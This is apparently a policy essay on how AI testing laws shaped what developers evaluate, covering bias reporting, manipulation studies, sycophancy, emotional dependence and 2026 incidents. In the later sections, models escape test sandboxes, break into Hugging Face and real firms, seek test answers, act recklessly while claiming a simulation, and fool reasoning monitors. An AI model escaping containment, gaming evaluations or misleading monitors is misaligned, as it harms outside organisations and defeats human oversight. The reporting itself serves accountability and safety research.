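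In these versions of the frameworks, which several companies have since revised, neglect explains the short list of risks and the little commitment to look beyond it better than displacement does. Displacement would produce the same pattern, but OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May 2025, before the EU had finished its Code and before California had passed SB 53. Both companies had restricted their frameworks to catastrophic risks on their own initiative. They may have had the coming law in mind, since the Code's third draft was public by March. But the final Code asks for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, so a company preparing for it would have had a reason to widen its search.

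### What developers publish about bias

Developers might also test for risks that aren't catastrophic. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports that developers published with 186 models, along with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored each on seven subjects, including bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, privacy and environmental costs. For each subject, a report got 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

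Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, against 2.64 for outside evaluations. Part of that gap exists because the researchers searched for outside work on each subject, so nearly everything they found addressed it. A developer's report, however, scored zero on every subject it omitted.

The trend over time is more useful. This table combines the study's quarterly averages for developers' release reports over longer periods, weighting each quarter by its number of models.

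| Models released | Number of models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| January to June 2024 | 33 | 0.91 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| July to December 2024 | 41 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| January to June 2025 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| July to September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The bias score fell by about two-thirds in the middle of 2024. The score for sensitive content fell by less at the same time, so part of the change may reflect which companies released models then, or a general move to less detailed reports. Something else contributed too, because Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same company at Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta reported its bias tests in some detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most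 recent one.

The rise in the last row came in the quarter when the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, but the law may not have caused it. The rise is based on 11 models, and sensitive content rose along with bias, so a few detailed reports could have produced the whole increase.

In September 2025 the researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One, from a for-profit company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." This is direct testimony that a legal requirement can lead a company to run a test. The same person said that bias got reasonable attention but wasn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Sensitive content, by contrast, got very intensive evaluation, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another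 interviewee said companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. Wagner described a similar reluctance to create damaging evidence in chemical companies, but these companies feared for their reputations.

Bias reporting fell in the same years that companies were writing frameworks about catastrophic risk, but we can't tell from Reuel and colleagues' study whether tests for weapons and cyberattacks pushed bias tests aside. They left out the joint reports that developers produced with outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, because those deal with subjects such as biosecurity. They therefore have no measure of dangerous-capability testing to compare with the decline in bias reporting. A company that kept testing for bias but stopped publishing the results would also get a lower score.

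### Requirements that arrive before the tests

A law can require developers to assess a risk that has no standard test yet, such as loss of control. *Bench-2-CoP* found that public benchmarks neglected this risk, as well as cyber offence and weapons. It sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code names. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether models invent facts, and 31.2% tested whether they perform reliably. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

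The count covers six popular public benchmarks, not the tests that companies build for themselves. It also depends on which six the researchers picked. Their survey of developers' documents lists a SecureBio biology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, but that test isn't one of the six.

A developer that faces a new testing requirement may have to invent the test. That takes much more specialist time than running an existing set of questions, so the requirement is probably most likely to displace other testing in the first year or two, while the few people able to design the new test are busy with it. Once the test exists, other teams can reuse it with little effort. Tests for harmful manipulation have gone through this process since 2025.

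### Harmful manipulation before and after the Code

OpenAI's first safety framework tracked persuasion as a severe risk, but OpenAI removed persuasion on April 15, 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered tracking persuasion one of the first framework's strengths, because similar frameworks at other companies didn't include it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritises a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last condition tends to exclude harms that build up gradually, such as users becoming dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told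 Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

A month later Anthropic published a policy that also left out persuasion. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had consulted experts and concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood".

The EU published the final Code on July 10, 2025, with harmful manipulation on its compulsory list. Anthropic says its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, published in December 2025, covers harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The company has kept its older policy as a voluntary one, which it says reflects its own view of best practice even where that differs from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four areas and also serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code.

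Both documents also serve to comply with California's law, but that can't be why they include manipulation, because California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover it. The EU's Code is by far the most likely reason. Each company had explained why manipulation didn't belong in its framework. Within months, the Code had made the subject compulsory for signatories, and both companies then included it in their compliance documents.

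Smaller companies may copy the same list. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based on the Code and California's law that includes manipulation among its four main risks. The sample also includes an instruction to identify any additional risks specific to the company's model, so a company that used all of it would look beyond the fixed list.

It is harder to tell whether the Code changed what OpenAI and Anthropic test, because a company can add a heading to a compliance document without doing much new work. In July 2026, the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported where the model stood in the three categories of the voluntary framework, which do not include manipulation: cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may have privately given a fuller account of manipulation to the EU's AI Office,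 since the Code has signatories report their assessments there.

### What Google DeepMind tested

Google DeepMind has published much more. In September 2025, about ten weeks after the final Code, it released a version of its framework that included harmful manipulation. It then tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation and, in March 2026, published a larger set of experiments on the same model.

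*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant first rated their opinion on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with a language model for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over cards with written information. The model and the cards both favoured one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, and told it either to pursue that goal with specific manipulative tactics or not to deceive anyone, depending on the participant. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, including by committing money.

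The model could change both what people believed and what they did. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the results, reports that the model was least effective on health and that success on one subject didn't predict success on another. Results also differed between countries, so a test confined to American voters could miss a model that manipulates Indian investors. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how well it changed people's minds, so a developer can't measure one and infer the other.

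These experiments probably weren't a response to the Code alone. Akbulut and colleagues based them on a classification of manipulation that DeepMind researchers had published in 2024, a year before the Code was final. They discuss the EU's definitions, which depend mainly on harmful outcomes, but they also chose to count attempts at manipulation that harm nobody. King doesn't mention EU law at all. The Code may have led DeepMind to formally add manipulation to its framework sooner, but the research would quite likely have gone ahead anyway.

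### A model that would argue for almost anything

DeepMind's tests didn't prevent a serious failure on a closely related subject. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research non-profit FAR.AI, measured how often models tried to persuade someone of clearly harmful ideas when asked to, such as support for mass murder or human trafficking. For ethical reasons, the study didn't test whether such arguments would work on real people.

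| Model | Share of clearly harmful requests attempted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | Close to 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Close to 0% |

The instructions told the models that this was a research study and that they should persuade as if their lives depended on it. When the researchers removed both sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75% of the time.

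OpenAI and Anthropic had left persuasion out of their voluntary frameworks, but their models refused almost all of these requests, while the model from the company that had included it mostly complied. The list of risks in a company's framework is evidently a poor guide to how its models behave.

DeepMind's large study wouldn't have revealed this problem because it measured how well the model could influence people about investments, dietary supplements and public policy. King notes that DeepMind separately tests its safeguards on dangerous subjects such as terrorism. Those tests either missed the problem or didn't lead Google to fix it before release. It is also unclear whether the Code covers this failure, since its definition of harmful manipulation concerns large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions. A recruiter's use of a model to radicalise one teenager at a time might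 not meet that definition.

The history of Google's models suggests that work on the required property did not draw its attention away from refusals. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came out before the Code was final, already attempted nearly all the harmful requests, and Kowal and colleagues found that the rate rose and fell sharply across successive Gemini Pro releases. Google doesn't seem to have reliably controlled this behaviour at any point, with or without a legal duty to test for manipulation.

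Kowal and colleagues also found a weakness in Google's first published results for Gemini 3 Pro. Google reported that the model tried to manipulate people more than earlier models did, but saw no evidence that it was more effective. Yet the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test had so few participants that the margins of error also allowed for no change. Kowal and colleagues think the newer model probably was more persuasive, which is a reasonable guess. A developer can therefore meet a testing requirement with an experiment too small to detect a problem, and truthfully report no evidence of one.

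Meta would be a useful comparison because it refused to sign the Code. Its July 2025 framework focused on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If Meta kept ignoring manipulation while the signatories tested for it, that would strengthen the case that the Code changed testing. The comparison would be imperfect because the AI Act itself still applies to Meta.

### Political bias and fairness

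On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Vendors can meet part of the standard by disclosing their evaluations, so companies that want federal contracts have a reason to run them. But the order doesn't require any tests, and developers that don't sell to the government can ignore it. OpenAI published a test of political bias in ChatGPT that October, and Anthropic published one for Claude in November.

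The order may have prompted these tests or brought them forward, but OpenAI had already begun to change its emphasis. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), an update to its rules for model behaviour, stressed "intellectual freedom" in February, five months before the order. Trump had taken office in January, and conservatives had long complained that chatbots leaned left. OpenAI could have been anticipating the new government's wishes, trying to keep customers with different politics, or both. If companies respond to a government's known preferences before it issues a rule, comparing the months before and after the rule will understate the government's influence.

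Fairness lost official support over the same period. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In March the US government removed fairness from the instructions for researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute, and in June it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither institute had ever required developers to test for bias, so no legal duty disappeared, but developers lost a sign that governments cared about the results of such tests.

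These decisions came too late to explain the fall in bias reporting. The average score had already dropped to 0.32 in the second half of 2024 and was slightly higher, at 0.42, in the first half of 2025. Official indifference may have helped to keep the score low. The interviewee who spoke of downplaying bias mentioned the political climate, but it isn't clear whether that company tested less or only said less about its tests.

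The procurement order could also displace work on other kinds of bias, even at companies with enough staff to do both. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models shouldn't promote. A company that hopes for federal contracts might worry that publishing results on racial bias would make it look partisan, and drop the subject while it expands its work on political bias. The order could instead make it easier to test for other biases. A common test for political bias gives a model two versions of a request that differ only in their politics, and the same software can compare requests that differ only in a name or a dialect. No published figures show which effect is larger.

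### Which came first, the law or the list?

Legal and company lists of what to test agree on most subjects, largely because lawmakers copied what companies were doing. California turned an existing industry practice into a legal duty. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says it draws on industry best practice and developers' experience. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which came out the month the Code became final, matched the Code's safety measures to what companies were already doing.

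Companies also told lawmakers what they wanted the law to require. In 2025, Anthropic proposed a federal law that would make developers publish how they handle serious risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and models that act autonomously against their developers' intentions. California's SB 53, signed later that year, covers similar ground. California may not have taken its list of risks from Anthropic, since researchers had been discussing these dangers for years. But when a company tests for something it asked lawmakers to require, its testing is not evidence that the law influenced what it tests.

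Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, so if one developer voluntarily invents a better test, others may have to adopt something comparable. DeepMind has released the materials for its manipulation experiments, so they could become the standard that regulators expect from everyone.

The law should therefore make the most difference at companies that had been doing the least testing. Six companies that promised frameworks in Seoul, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, hadn't published one when Stelling and colleagues did their scoring. A requirement could get such companies to start testing without displacing much existing work. The law has had less to add at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

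Publicity gives developers another reason to concentrate on the dangers that now appear in law. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that journalists and developers both favour tests of dramatic capabilities. A report that a model can plan a cyberattack gets attention and advertises the model's capability. Measuring how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use takes careful work that few people will read about, and a headline reporting a 1% rate would attract almost as much attention as one reporting 50%. Leicht offers no data on how much publicity affects developers' choices, but it would narrow the range of failures they test for even in a country with no AI law.

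The law's clearest effect on the leading developers is that OpenAI and Anthropic now promise to assess manipulation. It probably also brought forward DeepMind's decision to do the same, and the procurement order probably brought forward the tests for political bias. In each case a company added a subject, and there is no good evidence that it dropped another to make room.

Developers still test for some failures that no law names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model avoids destroying data by accident and whether it asks for confirmation when it operates a computer. Customers would soon complain about either failure, so developers have a reason to test for both even without a legal requirement. They don't have that reason to test for failures that customers don't notice.

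Copying the companies' lists into law could also make the neglect of those failures harder to correct. Companies wrote their lists without committing to search for new kinds of risk, and American legislators then enacted much the same lists. A company that might have widened its list later can now point out that it already covers everything the law requires.

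## Which failures of 2025 and 2026 did no required test cover?

In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Around the same time, some users became emotionally dependent on chatbots, and families blamed chatbots for suicides. In 2026 models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. No law required a test that would clearly have caught any of these failures. Whether required tests drew attention away from them depends on what the law required at the time, who had warned of the problem, and what developers were testing instead.

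### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI recognised the fault within three days and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

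None of the checks OpenAI ran before the launch specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Automated tests covered maths, coding, general usefulness and personality. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It also tested whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Experienced staff talked to the new version, and a small group of ordinary users tried it.

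The trial with users may even have hidden the problem. During training, a model gets a higher reward for better answers, and this update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so OpenAI thinks the ratings probably encouraged flattery. The trial also relied on what users liked, so a flattering model would tend to do well in it.

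Some of the expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the measured results were good. In a commentary on OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison considers this the biggest mistake in the affair (Willison, 2025). No law had required these tests, but a required test might give the same false reassurance.

OpenAI could have foreseen the failure. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had published ways to measure sycophancy, so OpenAI could also have tested for it.

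The law almost certainly didn't displace a sycophancy test. In April 2025 the EU's duties for general-purpose models were still more than three months away, and California hadn't passed SB 53. OpenAI may have been preparing for the EU rules, but it mentions no such pressure in its account. It says its process for reviewing general behaviour was less robust and formal than its process for the safety risks it already tracked. This was neglect, and the company's voluntary list of risks may have contributed to it. Showing that weapons tests displaced a sycophancy test would require records that staff proposed one but lacked the time or people to run it.

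Afterwards, in May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. Its GPT-5 system card, published that August, reported sycophancy results. OpenAI made the promise two months before the EU published its final Code, so public embarrassment is much more likely to have prompted it than the law.

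### Emotional dependence and self-harm

OpenAI's release tests also left out its researchers' work on emotional reliance on chatbots, according to the company's account of the flattery. OpenAI had known of the risk since at least August 2024, when it warned in GPT-4o's system card that users might form attachments to the model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, dies by suicide in Florida after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters |
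| October 2024 | His mother sues Character.AI |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, aged 16, dies by suicide in California after months of conversations with ChatGPT |
| May 2025 | New York enacts a law on AI companions |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| October 13, 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI says it will add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for new models |
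| November 5, 2025 | New York's law takes effect |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |

The families allege that the chatbots contributed to these deaths. A lawsuit doesn't establish that, and suicide usually has several causes.

OpenAI tested its models on self-harm, but not well enough in long conversations, where it mattered most. After the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in such conversations. A test that grades one answer to one question about suicide reveals little about how a model treats a teenager who has confided in it for months. Emotional dependence was a clearer omission, since OpenAI was studying it but could release a model without testing for it.

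The new laws deal mainly with self-harm. New York requires companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. Companies must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Neither law requires a company to test a model for emotional dependence before releasing it.

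OpenAI's October 2025 additions went beyond what SB 243 required. The law may still have encouraged them, because legislators had introduced the bill in January and companies could expect it to pass. But the governor signed it only two weeks before the additions, and OpenAI said it had worked on them with more than 170 mental health experts, which must have started well before the signing. The Raines' lawsuit gave OpenAI another strong reason to act. The timing is consistent with a combined response to lawsuits, bad publicity and expected legislation, and measuring the effect of each would require OpenAI's internal planning documents.

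The lawsuits had force partly because the families had the kind of evidence that the victims in Wagner's account of chemicals usually lacked. Chatbots keep records of conversations, which a family can read after a death. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot and gradually stops seeing friends leaves the same kind of record, but nobody has much reason to read it. Legal pressure will therefore probably remain stronger for self-harm than for dependence.

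That could lead to displacement in future, if a company moves its mental health staff from research into dependence to the protocols that the law requires. There is no good evidence that this has happened. The failures that prompted the laws were plain neglect, because American law required no competing tests of these chatbots when the two boys died. Staff records from before and after January 2026 would help show whether the new duties have caused any displacement.

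### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

When testers have a model try to break into a practice network, they often switch off the safeguards that customers get, because they want to know the most the model can do. In these cases, developers were testing the dangerous capability but failed to check whether the test itself was safe.

In July 2026 several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models shared discoveries on an improvised message board, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did so largely to look for answers to the test. An internal research model did most of this.

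Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and Anthropic later found a fourth. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, so no model had to defeat the controls to get out. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

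OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that Irregular had a similar incident with OpenAI's models. The same statement describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools. The institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the exercise, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Several developers rely on the same few outside testers, so one mistake in setting up a test can affect more than one developer.

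The EU's Code makes cyber offence and loss of control compulsory subjects for testing, but no law specifically required developers to test how a model would behave if a supposedly sealed exercise turned out to be connected to the internet. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, six months before the EU's duties applied, so the law didn't start them.

#### What the companies knew beforehand

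OpenAI had direct warning in late May, when one of its teams saw models reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. When the models' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team repaired the faults it knew about and testing resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or why it mattered.

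OpenAI also had software for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it used on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. From at least late May onwards, OpenAI was neglecting a danger it knew about.

Anthropic's case is more mixed. Leaving a practice network open to the internet is an elementary mistake, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections before each test would have helped reveal it. A model's behavior once online was harder to predict. In its September assessment, Anthropic says it had already reported milder recklessness in earlier models. But it had never tried an exercise that gave conflicting signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted area.

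In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Claude Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

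Companies rarely document why they did less about a failure, but Anthropic gives a specific reason why Mythos 5 may have been worse than its other models. It had trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version without this training because employees found it much more usable and the safety tests showed only a small difference. The decision was based on usability rather than a legal test. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the training out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

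Other safety work may have played a part. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." This was a gap in a large voluntary programme, and nothing suggests that anyone had been watching those evaluations more closely before.

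The law could also have contributed by increasing the amount of testing. Every cybersecurity test of a powerful model carries some risk of an accident, so if the EU's duties led companies to run more tests without better containment, they also created more chances for an accident. That would be a harmful side effect of testing rather than displacement. To check for it, investigators would need to know how many tests each company ran before and after August 2025, and how carefully it checked the environment each time. The companies' accounts don't include this information. On the available evidence, the weak containment and monitoring at both companies resulted from neglect, while the severity of Mythos 5's behaviour was hard to foresee.

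#### What they test now

Anthropic has added versions of these situations to its standard tests. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lies outside the permitted area. In another, the model can't finish an ordinary programming task without trying to escape its test environment.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
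| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% of runs | 59% of runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models do better, but the percentages are hard to interpret. They probably overstate how often bad behaviour would occur in a fixed environment, because another AI system runs the exercise and tries to provoke it. The exercise is also a simulation, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that they were in one. Nobody knows how they would act if they mistook a real situation for a simulation.

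OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and evaluations where they use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This kind of monitoring can fail when the model's reasoning is wrong. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor mainly the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

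### Does EU law cover a test that escapes?

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development work on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But as MLex (2026) reports, it's unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, argues that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's duty to report serious incidents. That duty applies to providers of models on the market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. Küsters calls the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. The EU's Code requires companies to assess how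 well their models could carry out cyberattacks, but if Küsters is right, the Act lets them decide how safely to run those tests before release.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including this sort of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this position doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the law would need updating if the exemption covers models that escape.

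In January, before any of these incidents became public, Kwon and Casper (2026) noted in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the Act covers systems a company puts into service for its own use, but that the boundary between such use and exempt research was untested.

The exemption seems a good defence while a test stays contained, but a weaker one once a model attacks outsiders, because real-world testing isn't exempt. Legislators probably wrote that exception for planned trials, not accidents, so a court could decide either way. A company would also find it harder to rely on the exemption if the model was already on sale at the time of the test.

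The Commission's inquiry may force an answer. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). On October 9 the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

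As of December 6, 2026, the Commission hadn't announced a formal investigation. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, for which the Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. If that interpretation prevails, developers will have a legal reason to check whether their tests are safe to run, as well as checking the results.

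### Could a longer list have caught these failures?

Many developers and researchers doubt that any list of tests written in advance could be complete. Anthropic writes that nobody knows how to build evaluations that reliably reveal every failure before release, because a model might misbehave in a vast range of conditions. OpenAI concluded from the flattery case that some problems become visible only when people use the model. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, so a developer can test for the right failure and still get a misleading result.

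This is a good argument against relying on a list alone, but it doesn't show that these failures were unforeseeable. Staff at the companies had discussed or written about sycophancy, emotional reliance and reckless agents before the harm occurred. The companies mostly lacked tests of the particular circumstances, such as months of conversation with a teenager or a practice network with an open connection. Adding "sycophancy" to a legal list would probably have helped, because developers already knew how to measure it. "Loss of control" was on the EU's list well before the break-ins, but listing it didn't prevent them, because someone still had to imagine the situation in which control might fail.

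Warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. After any serious failure, investigators search for people who saw it coming, and in a large company they will usually find someone. A fair judgement would also count the warnings that came to nothing. If expert testers say that most updates feel slightly off, OpenAI's decision to launch in April 2025 was more reasonable than it now appears. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often testers report this.

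## How can a law require tests without narrowing the search?

Adding more required tests helps with only some failures. Legislators can also keep the subjects of tests secret, revise the list of tests after incidents, hold companies liable for harm regardless of what they tested, or require developers to look for risks themselves. Each of these options has drawbacks, and there is little evidence for most of them.

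### How the EU's open duty works

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess four compulsory risks and to follow a set procedure for finding others. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory first lists the risks its model might pose within five broad types, such as risks to public health. The list must take account of what the company knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and "near misses", events that could have become serious incidents but didn't. It must also draw on outside evidence, such as published research, incident databases or interviews with people the model affects.

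The company then considers how quickly the harm from each candidate could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and what would cause it. An appendix gives 37 possible causes, including a tendency to invent information, discriminatory bias and the number of people using the model. Finally, the company decides which candidates count as systemic risks.

A company could, for example, honestly drop the subject of emotional dependence on chatbots without running any tests. Public mental health is one of the examples the company must draw on, and any reasonable search would turn up the research and lawsuits of 2025. The list of possible causes includes both persuasive ability and a large number of users. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people became attached to much weaker chatbots years ago.

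The Code also gives companies a reason to keep the list short, because every risk they identify adds work. For each one, a company must write scenarios, run state-of-the-art evaluations, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and monitor the model after release. It usually has to bring in independent evaluators too. The Code treats 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, which protects the tests of listed risks from a rushed launch. But a company that doubts whether a risk qualifies can avoid all this work by deciding that it doesn't. A lighter duty for doubtful cases, such as a few days of exploratory testing and a written explanation, would weaken the incentive to leave them off the list.

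Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". For instance, testers might give a model a long task and watch what it does, instead of marking its answers against a key. However, the Code requires this testing for each risk the company has already identified, to understand that risk better. Someone exploring cyber offence may well notice that the model lies about its work, and the company must take such information into account when it next compiles its list of risks. But the Code doesn't oblige anyone to explore behaviour unconnected to a listed risk.

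Signatories must also review their whole framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if an incident or near miss suggests that it is inadequate. Incidents involving similar models count, so a break-in by one company's model could require a competitor to review its own framework.

### What changed in 2026

Companies have written more since these duties began. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. The Index credits DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework, and Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, and the grades for frameworks ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek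 and Mistral.

DeepMind's additions mostly match subjects that the Code or California's law already names, so they look like a response to the closed part of the rules. Meta's change is closer to what an open duty is meant to encourage, but Meta refused to sign the Code. The Index is also hard to compare with the framework scores of December 2025 because the two use different criteria. In those scores, no company got above 10% for committing to look for unlisted kinds of risk.

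Fuller frameworks don't necessarily mean more testing. The Index describes them as having "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At xAI, it found no procedure linking breaches of the company's danger thresholds to its release decisions. There is little sign so far that the open duty has widened companies' searches, but the EU's duties had applied for only ten months when the Index stopped collecting evidence, and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone.

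### Can a regulator enforce a duty to look?

Critics of open duties, which require companies to identify their own risks, object that such duties are too vague to enforce. An inspector can ask for the result of a test named in the law, but a company that lists only a few risks under an open duty can reply that it looked and found no others.

A dispute in California shows that specific commitments are much easier to enforce than vague ones. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. The group could do this because OpenAI had promised particular documents. If OpenAI had only promised to stay alert to new dangers, the group would have had much less to check. Even specific promises are hard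 to police under California's SB 53, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

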